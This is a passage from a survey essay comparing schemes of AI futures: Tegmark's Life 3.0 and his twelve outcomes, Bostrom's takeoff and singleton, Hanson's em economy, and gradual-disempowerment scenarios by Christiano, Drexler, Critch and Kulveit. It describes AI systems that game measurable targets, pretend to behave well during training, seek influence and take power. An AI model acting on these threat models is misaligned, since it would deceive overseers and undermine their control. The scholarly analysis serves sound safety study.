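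A software agent that can rewrite its own code but cannot build chips fits none of Tegmark's three stages. Hardware evolves in Life 1.0 and 2.0, and Life 3.0 designs its own, but people designed this agent's hardware. The agent may be able to copy itself to other computers, but only while people go on making them. If it designs a better chip and a company manufactures it, the agent arguably qualifies as Life 3.0, because Tegmark's definition requires life to design its hardware but does not mention building it. The company could still stop the agent by closing the factory, which matters more for control than how the agent is classified.

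Some critics reject Tegmark's definition of life. Keating suggests that it could include a thermostat and might not include a bacterium. Neither example works, since bacteria replicate and thermostats do not. Mules are a better counterexample, because they are plainly alive but almost always sterile. A computer worm copies itself, but few people would call it alive. Wyatt (2020), in *Life 3.0 Max Tegmark Book Review*, places Tegmark among thinkers who see life in purely mechanistic terms. If Tegmark wrote "system" instead of "life", he could keep the distinction between redesigning software and redesigning hardware, but he would lose the claim that intelligent machines continue a story that began with bacteria.

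### Major transitions in evolution

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a list of eight major transitions in evolution. As *Early evolution without a tree of life* summarises it, the list begins with replicating molecules coming together in compartments. It continues with chromosomes, DNA with proteins, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular organisms, colonies and human societies.

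According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry defined a transition mainly as a change in how life stores and transmits information. They added that after a transition, entities that could once replicate independently can replicate only as parts of a larger unit. The complex cell, for example, most likely came from the union of a bacterium and a host, both descended from organisms that lived and reproduced on their own.

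A transition can meet one criterion without meeting the other. Language gave people a new way to pass on information, but it did not fuse them into a larger organism. One leading approach now uses only the second criterion, which removes both sex and language from the list, as *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* explains. Life 3.0 would probably meet the first criterion, since it could edit its own plans before passing them on. It would meet the second only if machines lost the ability to replicate separately. Kurzweil's merger of people and technology would meet the second if neither could reproduce without the other.

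The table shows which events begin a new stage in each scheme:

| Event | Growth modes | Six epochs | Life 1.0 to 3.0 | Major transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complex cells | No | No | No | Yes |
| Brains | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human beings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farming | Yes | No | No | No |
| Industry | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the arrival of human beings begins a new stage in all four schemes, and the schemes date it differently. Hanson's forager mode starts about 2 million years ago, and Tegmark's Life 2.0 about 100,000 years ago. Biologists also disagree with one another. Nick Lane lists ten great inventions of evolution, including sight and death, while Eugene Koonin's six transitions include the origin of viruses. The boundaries depend heavily on what an author has chosen to follow, so an event that begins the next stage in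 one scheme may not begin one in another.

### Direction and approval

Evolution has not followed the pattern that numbered stages suggest, in which history moves in one direction and each stage replaces the last. Bacteria did not disappear when animals began to learn, and *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler and more complex forms coexist after a transition. Nor does a transition need a long-term goal. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives the example of chromosomes, which may have evolved because linked genes replicate at the same time and so conflict less with one another. Chromosomes made complex networks of genes possible only afterwards. Such a transition changes what can evolve next but does not determine what will evolve. If the same holds for machines that redesign themselves, their arrival would not determine whether people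 live alongside them, and none of the schemes can be used to predict whether they will.

The words "next stage" also make a change sound like an improvement. Tegmark calls Life 3.0 a "final upgrade" that would free life from its "evolutionary shackles", and a reader could easily conclude that anyone who opposed it was holding life back. But the third stage could be worse than the second by Tegmark's own values. He told Ask A Biologist that trying to make humanity obsolete as fast as possible was "embarrassingly unambitious and lame", and in Axios' *Life's third act* (2017) he asks what the point would be of uploading yourself into a robot that felt nothing. A world populated entirely by such robots could meet his definition of Life 3.0, which covers design and replication but not experience.

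A defender of the scheme can reply that a classification may be useful without predicting anything. Doctors sort burns by degree without implying that a first-degree burn will turn into a third-degree one. Hanson and Kurzweil cannot use this defence, because Hanson extrapolates from his growth modes and Kurzweil predicts his last two epochs. It suits Tegmark better, because in *Life 3.0* he calls it a mistake to ask passively what will happen, tells readers to ask what should happen instead, and describes twelve possible outcomes.

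Read this way, Tegmark's scheme is a practical guide to how far an AI system depends on people. If an agent can rewrite its own code but needs somebody else to make its chips, its owners or a government could exploit that dependence. They could not do so if the agent also ran the mines, factories and power stations. Tegmark also reports that many researchers think Life 3.0 may arrive within the coming century. His three stages provide no evidence for this forecast, since life on Earth has moved from one stage to the next only once.

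## Pictures of the world after superintelligence, 2014–2017

Three books published between 2014 and 2017 tried to describe the world after machines had overtaken people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued step by step from the speed of machine improvement to the question of who would rule afterwards. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumed a single new technology and used standard economics to work out how it would affect pay, cities and daily life. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark listed end states and asked his readers which they wanted.

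### From a fast takeoff to a single ruler

Bostrom adopted Good's idea that machines would improve machines and tried to estimate how quickly it would happen. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book, gives Bostrom's formula, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Early on, human developers supply nearly all the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it.

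Suppose the developers contribute 100 units of effort a month and the system contributes units equal to its ability score. At a score of 10, the total is 110, and doubling the score barely changes it. At a score of 1,000, the total is 1,100, and doubling the score nearly doubles it. The system's ability then grows exponentially if the difficulty of improving it stays the same, but at a constant pace if the difficulty rises in step with the score. Grace explains in *Superintelligence 6* that Bostrom expected the difficulty to fall and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

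He then compared the length of the takeoff with the time separating competing projects. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. If rival AI projects were that far apart and a takeoff lasted a few months, the leader would finish its takeoff before any other project began one. It would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of that chapter, defines this as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination.

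A leader that used this advantage to stop everybody else from catching up would become a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton can contain many groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does. In a multipolar world, many AI systems, firms or states hold power after the transition, and none can overrule the rest.

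Whoever has the advantage may not use it. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs. Bostrom thought a machine might be less cautious than a government. A participant in Grace's discussion gave the example of a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of being destroyed. The American government would probably have refused it, but an AI that cared only about the expected result might accept.

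The outcome then depends on the singleton's goals. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). He also argues that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, including survival, more resources and protection of their existing goals (the instrumental convergence thesis). A machine with a badly chosen goal would therefore have as much reason to seek power as one with a good goal. Brundage quotes the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who suggests that an AI instructed to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". In a multipolar world, another actor might be able to switch such a machine off.

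Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad. A good one could end arms races, prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, and stop competition from gradually producing a population with nothing worth living for. But if a singleton adopted ruinous policies, its people would have nowhere to emigrate, and it would have no rivals to overtake it or show it a better example, as a single state does. With good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last for ever. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

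### When the leader is only months ahead

Four years is a long lead in a commercial race. Suppose that the leading project is six months ahead and that, during the takeoff, each project's ability doubles at the same fixed interval. The leader stays six months ahead throughout, but the size of its advantage depends on how fast everyone is moving:

| Time for ability to double | Leader's ability relative to a rival six months behind |
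|---|---|
| One month | 64 times |
| Three months | 4 times |
| One year | 1.4 times |
| Four years | 1.1 times |

In the top row, the leader might well be able to do as it liked. In the bottom two rows, a few rivals acting together could probably restrain it. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point with an American who goes to bed when China is six months ahead and wakes up to find that China has fusion power and starships. Its author doubts that this could happen while computing power is often the limiting resource.

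In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that growth after the crossover could give the leading project a decisive advantage even in a moderate takeoff. The main objection concerns the project's size. A participant in Grace's discussion considered the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that increase would bring it to only about $10 trillion, compared with world output of around $80 trillion in 2014. Christiano added that a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

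The participant replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it could steal from others or take over their armies. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, so a government would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the reverse. He and Bostrom disagreed mostly about how quickly AI's abilities would change, since he agreed that a very rapid change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

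Several critics doubt that one project could ever pull so far ahead. Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, argues that intelligence is a collection of many useful mental modules and that "there's no one place to improve it", so innovations would come from all over the economy, as they usually do. Grace observes that until the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar rate. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might hit a wall of complexity that also limits human brains, which might explain why whales and elephants, with larger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Bostrom's case is circular because his arguments for a fast takeoff are plausible only to someone who already expects one.

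In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) answered the claim that a winner would have to produce more innovations than everybody else combined. A leader can use other people's discoveries while hiding its own. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year, and the leader makes 10 of them and keeps them secret while everyone else publishes. After ten years the leader has 1,000 discoveries and its rivals have 900, which puts them more than a year behind. Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years might be enough. His reply depends on secrecy, and a rival with good spies would close much of the gap.

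The historical cases are hard to apply. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, but they had the help of epidemics and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit human factions too. The American atomic monopoly is a closer parallel, but participants in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether it was decisive. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have defeated it. Grace noted that the United States was a large fraction of the world, and that a small group could hardly have achieved what the country might have.

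*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, another Astral Codex Ten post, considers what China might do if the United States were about to reach superintelligence three months before it. If both governments believed that the first to get there would win everything, China would have a reason to attack American data centres, so a three-month lead could start a war even if it was too short to determine who won it.

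In the version of the argument that governments now hear, a country takes the place of Bostrom's project. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He treated a lead of one to three years as enough. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for an American race against China needs several separate premises, the first being that any AI could give one superpower such an advantage over another. An American victory would also be worth little if the Americans could not control the system they built.

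Bostrom's book supported research on how to control superintelligence. If the first superintelligence might be the last one that people could influence, its developers could not learn by trial and error, and researchers had to start long before anyone knew how to build it. Brundage accepted this conclusion, although he considered the single-winner argument unsettled. He also reported that Elon Musk had donated $10 million for safety research, including $1.5 million for a centre directed by Bostrom. He found the book less detailed on policy. Bostrom wanted society to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but said little about which technologies belonged in each group.

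The value of early safety research depends on the speed of the takeoff. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue that a slow takeoff would alarm the public and might prompt hundreds of times as much safety work as came before it. They also think it would make a multipolar world more likely. Early work therefore matters most if the takeoff is fast, as Bostrom feared, because there would be no time for a late effort. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists questions that a method for controlling AI would not settle by itself, such as what rights digital beings should have and who should own resources in space. Bostrom could leave such questions to a well-designed singleton, but in a multipolar world people would have to answer them quickly.

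### Hanson's economy of copied brains

Hanson's world is multipolar, and he described it in far more detail. He assumed that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. He called this model an em, short for emulation. An em would think and behave like the person whose brain was scanned, and its owner could copy it like any other file. In *The Age of Em*, he expected cheap ems within perhaps a century.

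Hanson thought human brains might be copied onto computers before anybody designed an equally capable AI. In a talk on the book, he said he had asked AI researchers how far their field had come towards human ability. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no sign of acceleration, and he calculated that the rest would take two to four centuries. Copying a brain might be quicker, just as a programmer can move old software to a new computer by making the new machine imitate the old one, without understanding how the software works.

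Hanson's most important result concerns wages. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the sum of these costs:

- renting and running enough hardware for one em brain;
- training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies;
- whatever extra it takes to persuade two productive ems to compete for that type of job.

The last cost is there because a single trained em with no competitor could charge a monopoly price. The second becomes tiny when there are many copies. Suppose, with invented figures, that hardware and electricity cost $2 an hour, that training a lawyer costs $500,000, and that each copy works for 10,000 hours:

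| Trained copies | Training cost per hour of work | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $52 |
| 100 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| 10,000 | Half a cent | About $2 |

If law firms are paying $30 an hour, anyone who owns a trained em can make another copy and earn about $28 an hour on it. Others will do the same, and the extra lawyers will push the wage down to about $2, where another copy no longer makes a profit. If hardware then becomes cheaper, the wage falls again. A human lawyer who needs $10 an hour for food and rent cannot work for that.

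Ordinary workers are safe from this process because nobody can manufacture them. When demand for lawyers rises, new ones take more than twenty years to raise and train, and existing lawyers can earn good money in the meantime. Hanson accepted that minimum-wage laws could keep pay higher, but thought they would put the places that passed them at a disadvantage. In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, the economist Eli Dourado agrees that the wage would equal the cost of renting a machine to do the job, and that anyone without capital would live at subsistence as the number of workers or their equivalents rose into the trillions.

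The same change explains Hanson's forecast that the economy might double every few weeks. Today, a country that builds more factories soon runs short of people to work in them, so each new factory adds less output than the one before. If the country could manufacture workers too, output could grow as fast as factories could make more factories, computers and ems.

The speed of an em's mind would also be an economic choice. Running the same brain twice as fast takes roughly twice as much hardware, so a finished task costs about the same at either speed. An employer would pay for speed where delay was expensive. A manager with a hundred ems waiting for her decisions should run faster than they do. An em that operates a crane would gain little by thinking a thousand times faster than the crane can move.

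Fast minds would in turn change cities. A city today grows until traffic and rents outweigh the benefit of being near other people. Ems could meet in virtual offices without travelling, which would remove much of the traffic, but their signals would still take time to travel. A signal takes at least a fifteenth of a second to reach a computer 10,000 kilometres away and return, which an em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience as more than a minute. At 10 kilometres, the wait would seem like less than a tenth of a second. Ems that had to talk to one another would therefore crowd together, and Hanson pictured most of them in a few enormous, dense cities.

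Humans would lose their jobs without necessarily becoming poor. Bryan Caplan, an economist and a friend of Hanson's, reported in Econlib that the two agreed that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to subsist, while people would continue to consume well above subsistence. People could do so only by owning assets. Someone with shares in an economy that doubled every month would soon be rich, but someone with only labour to sell would depend on charity or the state. Hanson tried to reassure his readers by pointing out that nearly all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replied that such attempts to calm people "consistently backfire".

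Caplan's more damaging objection, in Econlib (2016), concerns whom employers would copy. Hanson often argues that ems will behave in a certain way because humans usually do, but he also says that nearly all ems will be copied from a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks why employers would not choose the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Such ems would differ so much from typical humans that most of Hanson's social detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth. A defender could answer that the most docile worker is not always the most productive, because many jobs need ambition, humour or a willingness to argue with the boss. That may save some of the detail, but it does not justify using average human behaviour as a guide.

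The technologies have also arrived in a different order from the one Hanson expected. By 2026, nobody had emulated a human brain, but AI systems built without brain emulation were doing a good deal of the programming in AI laboratories. His chapters on em families and friendships depend on human-like workers, but his wage argument needs only workers that an owner can copy cheaply. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies much the same reasoning to AGI. It argues that in the short run, the number of AI workers might grow faster than the supply of machinery and buildings for them to use, which would push wages down, although better technology could make labour productive enough to offset this. In the long run, technical progress would probably slow while land and energy stayed scarce, and human wages would very likely fall below subsistence.

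Hanson's book supported an approach in which social scientists take one disruptive technology, assume ordinary economics still holds, and work out the consequences instead of declaring the future unknowable. Epoch AI's wage analysis is an example. The approach offers little guidance on how to give a machine good goals, since ems would start with human ones. It does suggest paying more attention to who owns property before wages collapse.

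### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

Tegmark wanted to show how widely his futures could differ, and he did not derive them from a single assumption. He looked thousands of years ahead. The table follows the short descriptions in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded.

| Outcome | Superintelligence exists? | Humans survive? | Who is in control? |
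|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | No single ruler; property rights keep the peace |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | An AI that openly enforces strict rules |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | A hidden AI; people feel that they are in control |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | People, except that an AI blocks any other superintelligence |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | The people who confine the AI |
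| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | An AI that keeps people like zoo animals |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | AI, after getting rid of people |
| Descendants | Yes | No | AI, after people accept it as their heir |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | People, cyborgs and uploads, without private property |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A surveillance state that bans some AI research |
| Reversion | No | Yes | People who have gone back to a pre-technological life |
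| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody |

"Uploads" are minds transferred to computers, much like Hanson's ems. The boundaries between outcomes depend on the criteria used. Innovation Vista, a consultancy, lists the gatekeeper among the outcomes that prevent superintelligence, although the gatekeeper is itself superintelligent. The consultancy also explains that an egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence because nobody there has an incentive to build it.

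The protector god is an AI that knows and can do nearly everything, and uses this power to make people as happy as possible. People also value the feeling that they run their own lives, so it intervenes only in ways that preserve that feeling and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. To cure a cancer, for instance, it might arrange for a biologist to notice an odd result and let her find the rest, rather than publish the cure itself. Patients would die while she worked, so the AI would have to allow some preventable suffering to preserve people's sense of independence.

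Bostrom had described something similar in 2005, a superintelligent singleton that the people living under it could hardly detect. They would be mistaken about who was in charge, and no election or revolution could change that. Whether this outcome is good depends on whether one values being in control or only feeling in control. The scenario requires somebody to have built the AI, given it an accurate idea of human happiness, and then either kept the secret or let the AI erase it.

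In the enslaved-god outcome, people confine a superintelligence and make it produce technology and wealth for them. Conn writes that the results can be good or bad depending on who controls it. A democratic body might use it to end poverty, or a dictator could use it to make his rule permanent. The controllers would have a decisive strategic advantage over everybody else for as long as the confinement held, though Vinge doubted that it could hold for long. Even secure confinement could be morally wrong. A machine without experiences would simply be a very powerful tool, but if it has experiences and minds being kept captive, its owners' prosperity depends on the suffering of a conscious being.

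Tegmark's list gives end states without the events that lead to them, so it is hard to judge how likely or stable they are. The libertarian utopia, for example, requires superintelligences to keep respecting the property of much weaker humans. A case for this outcome would need to explain why the machines would not change the law, or outbid people for land and energy until those people had nothing left. Keating asks what would happen if two AIs fought over scarce resources, a possibility that most of the outcomes leave out. Tegmark does begin the book with a fictional story about the arrival of advanced AI, but a single story cannot show how each of the twelve outcomes would come about.

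He could reply that people have to choose a destination before they look for a route, as the NASA engineers did with their trip to Jupiter. Working backwards shows that the protector god would first require somebody to solve alignment, while the enslaved god would require containment that never fails and an institution that people could trust with the AI. This method produces useful research questions, but it cannot show that either outcome is possible.

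### Asking people which future they want

Tegmark wanted people to choose a future instead of trying to predict it, and wanted the public to take part. He wrote in *Superintelligence survey* (2017) that a future that benefits as many people as possible has to include as many voices as possible. In a review of Tegmark's book, Smolin quotes another reason from its last pages: people who think about the future they would like, instead of the one that scares them, can find goals worth working for.

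The institute invited readers to answer an online survey and published the first 14,866 responses. It asked whether they wanted superintelligence, when they expected it, who should be in control, and which of the twelve outcomes they preferred. It also asked whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into space, and what a future civilisation should strive for.

Anybody who came across the survey could take part, so its results are less reliable than those of a random sample of the same size, which would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. Its respondents were people interested enough in a book about superintelligence, or in the institute, to find the page and fill in the form. If half the public wanted superintelligence and those people were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, 75 per cent of the answers would be in favour, and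 collecting a million more in the same way would not correct the error. The choice among the twelve scenarios also does not show how much risk respondents would accept to get the one they prefer, such as how much risk of the conquerors scenario somebody would accept to get the libertarian utopia.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a national survey of 2,000 American adults. According to the institute, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported unregulated development as it stood. The institute had an interest in the result, since it released the figures together with a public call to prohibit superintelligence, and the wording of such questions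 can change the answers considerably.

*Life 3.0* had supported a broad agenda of making AI beneficial through technical safety research and public debate about goals. By 2025, Tegmark's institute was campaigning for a future that his list barely covers, in which people keep using less powerful AI but the law bans building superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry, who backed the call, said that people could get the most from AI without superintelligence. In the two nearest outcomes on the list, a surveillance state or a superintelligent gatekeeper enforces the ban, which suggests how hard enforcement might be.

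## Scenarios of gradual loss of control, 2019–2026

Bostrom's route to a singleton depends on one project getting far ahead of the others, which many of his critics doubted would happen. From 2019, several researchers asked what could go wrong if no project did. In their scenarios, companies and governments adopt AI over several years, and people end up with little say over their societies even though no single machine has seized power.

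Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) was one of the first published scenarios of gradual loss of control. He explained in a reply to a reader that he wanted to show failure under something like "business as usual". Readers could then separate their objections to a fast takeoff from objections to the claim that there is any danger at all.

### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

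Christiano's post describes two kinds of failure that could occur if developers have not solved alignment. One comes from the difference between goals people can measure and goals they cannot. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps Bob much less in deciding whether he should vote for her, because nobody can quickly score the answer. Machine learning therefore helps the campaign far more than it helps Bob.

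Suppose a police force tells an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first the system sends patrols to the right streets, and actual crime falls too. Later, the easiest way to lower the figure is to make complaints harder to file, so the system does that. Officials notice and switch to a survey of how safe people feel, so the system starts hiding police failures from the public. Each fix is harder than the last, until officials need AI to design the fixes, and that AI also pursues a measurable target. People do get richer for a while, so experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, and any state that slows down falls behind its rivals.

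The other failure comes from training, which keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that seeks influence and understands its situation will score well, because good results bring it trust and wider use, but so will a system that simply does its job. Extra tests for good behaviour may only select for systems that are better at pretending. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Developers might get systems that roughly do the right thing before any are sophisticated enough to pretend. But a great many goals give a system a reason to seek influence, and only a few match what its developers wanted.

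Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as people could replace them. The danger comes when society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might cause the first failures. These would put other systems in conditions unlike any in their training, and influence-seeking systems would then also lose their reason to cooperate. If people had promptly fixed every small failure, they might never have seen a medium-sized one that warned them of the danger.

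Similar systems are especially likely to fail together. The Gradient Institute points out that when AI agents share a flaw, they can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and a human supervisor will take their agreement as confirmation.

A gradual loss of control need not be peaceful. One reader complained that Christiano's wording made people imagine a future without robot armies, even though any effective army would be robotic by then. In AXRP (2021), a podcast interview, Christiano said that people could not simply go back once they had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, because they would have no other way to get it done and the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop them from trying.

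### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether superhuman ability had to belong to an agent with lasting goals. He proposed that it could be spread over many "services". A service, as Sotala (2020) defines it, performs a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. Superhuman translation would qualify because, although it requires wide knowledge of the world, the job ends when the text is finished.

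*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides from a talk, argues that AI services can take over AI research, because research and development consists of tasks and AI systems perform tasks. This includes building a new service whenever somebody needs one. On this view, a collection of services that can do this has general intelligence, even if no single service does. Good's feedback loop still operates, but across a whole industry instead of inside one machine.

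If a city wanted a bridge, for example, several services might propose designs, others might look for flaws in them, and another might predict which plans residents would dislike. The council would then choose a design. None of these services would have a stake in what the city built next year. Drexler also argued that collusion between such systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

Drexler's report was partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. The prediction has done less well, since a single large language model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions. Drexler wrote in 2023 that general agents seemed easier to reach than he had thought. Customers also have a reason to want them, because the owner of an agent that can earn money does not need to list the tasks involved. Developers could still follow the recommendation by limiting the task, time and resources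 they give to a general model, but this would not remove every risk. Drexler warned that services could help criminals, produce addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build.

### Critch's automated firms

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a danger that arises between systems. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, tells a story that he calls the Production Web:

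1. Technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and firms that do without it fall behind.
2. The most automated firms make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Together they cover mining, construction, energy and manufacturing, and need nothing from anybody else.
3. They replace their remaining workers, with generous pensions, and sell people very cheap goods. Competition law looks for harm to consumers and finds none.
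4. Regulators cannot keep up. Countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance.
5. People eventually agree that the firms are not working in their interest, but they now depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away.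 Similarly, shutting down or correcting one AI company might achieve little if another took its place.

The story depends on firms adopting the most efficient method almost as soon as it exists. One reviewer of the post objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Such friction would slow the Production Web and give governments more time, but it would stop the Production Web only if more automated firms never displaced the inefficient ones.

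### What safety researchers believed in 2020

By then, so many scenarios were in circulation that it was unclear which ones specialists took seriously. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The five were Bostrom's sudden takeover, Christiano's two failures, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

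The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each named scenario and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". These figures estimate the likely cause of a catastrophe if one occurred, not the chance of one occurring. Individual answers varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, yet 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less. For the sudden takeover, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 per cent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

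Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for a sudden takeover since entering the field. Some of them may have found a fast takeoff as plausible as before but come to expect another disaster first. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, who published the results in 2021, warned of flaws in the survey's design, including overlapping scenarios. Their respondents had also chosen to work on AI risk, and they answered before the public had used modern chatbots. Newer evidence was slow to appear, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still reported a lack of data on which scenarios experts found most plausible.

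### Why societies serve people

In Christiano's scenarios, failure begins with AI systems that do not do what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every system followed its instructions. People steer their societies deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because economies, cultures and states cannot function without them, and this influence is easy to overlook because they have always had it.

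People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and without massive redistribution firms would have little reason to make what people need. This could happen without any firm wanting it, because a company that has a manager approve every decision loses business to one that does not. Students who expect AI to take over translation also have less reason to learn Japanese, and the resulting shortage of translators pushes more firms towards AI. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Wages in the paper's simplified model rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so a few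 years of rising wages would not refute the argument.

Culture depends on people because ideas need human followers. A sect that tells its members to starve will soon die out, so there is a limit to how harmful a surviving idea can be. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such an idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. This shows that a pattern can spread through AI training, but the harm was small and developers now suppress the behaviour. The evidence about culture is the thinnest of the three, partly because culture also shapes what people want, so it is hard to tell when it has stopped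 serving them.

The argument about the state draws more on history. Governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers, willing soldiers and citizens who paid their taxes. Even a dictator needs police officers who obey. AI could supply the revenue, the soldiers and the officials. Countries that live largely on income such as oil revenue, which political scientists call "rentier states", tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

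### A state that no longer lives on wages

A hypothetical country shows how a loss in one area spreads to the others. At first, its government gets most of its revenue from taxes paid by workers. AI firms then take over most of the work, the economy grows, and the government's total revenue doubles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages and workers' spending | $80 billion | $20 billion |
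| Tax on AI firms | None | $160 billion |
| Other taxes | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Total revenue | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Loss if strikes halve human work for a year | $40 billion (40%) | $10 billion (5%) |
| Loss if firms paying a quarter of the AI tax leave | None | $40 billion (20%) |

Ministers who once feared a general strike now fear that the AI firms will move abroad. Schools also become a worse investment. If an extra $1 billion for schools once brought back $1.5 billion in later taxes on workers, it would now bring back less than $0.4 billion, assuming the return has fallen in proportion to those taxes. The treasury would get a better return from building power stations for data centres.

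Voters see what is happening and elect a party that uses the tax on AI firms to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government no longer needs its citizens' money. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the economic fix makes people more dependent on the state just as the state has less reason to serve them.

The AI firms spend part of their profits on lobbying and the media, as tobacco companies did for decades, to persuade the public that the tax is too high. A neighbouring country offers a lower rate, which strengthens their case. The government cuts the tax and then the payments. People could protest, but an automated police force can identify the organisers early, and it has no officers who might refuse to act against them.

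Real countries do not always follow this pattern. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet elected governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Good institutions can evidently survive when a state stops depending on people in one way. But Norwegians still pay taxes and staff their own army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. Nobody has seen a state that could do without its people's taxes, labour and military service all at once, so we cannot tell from either case what would happen in one.

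### Could aligned AI protect people?

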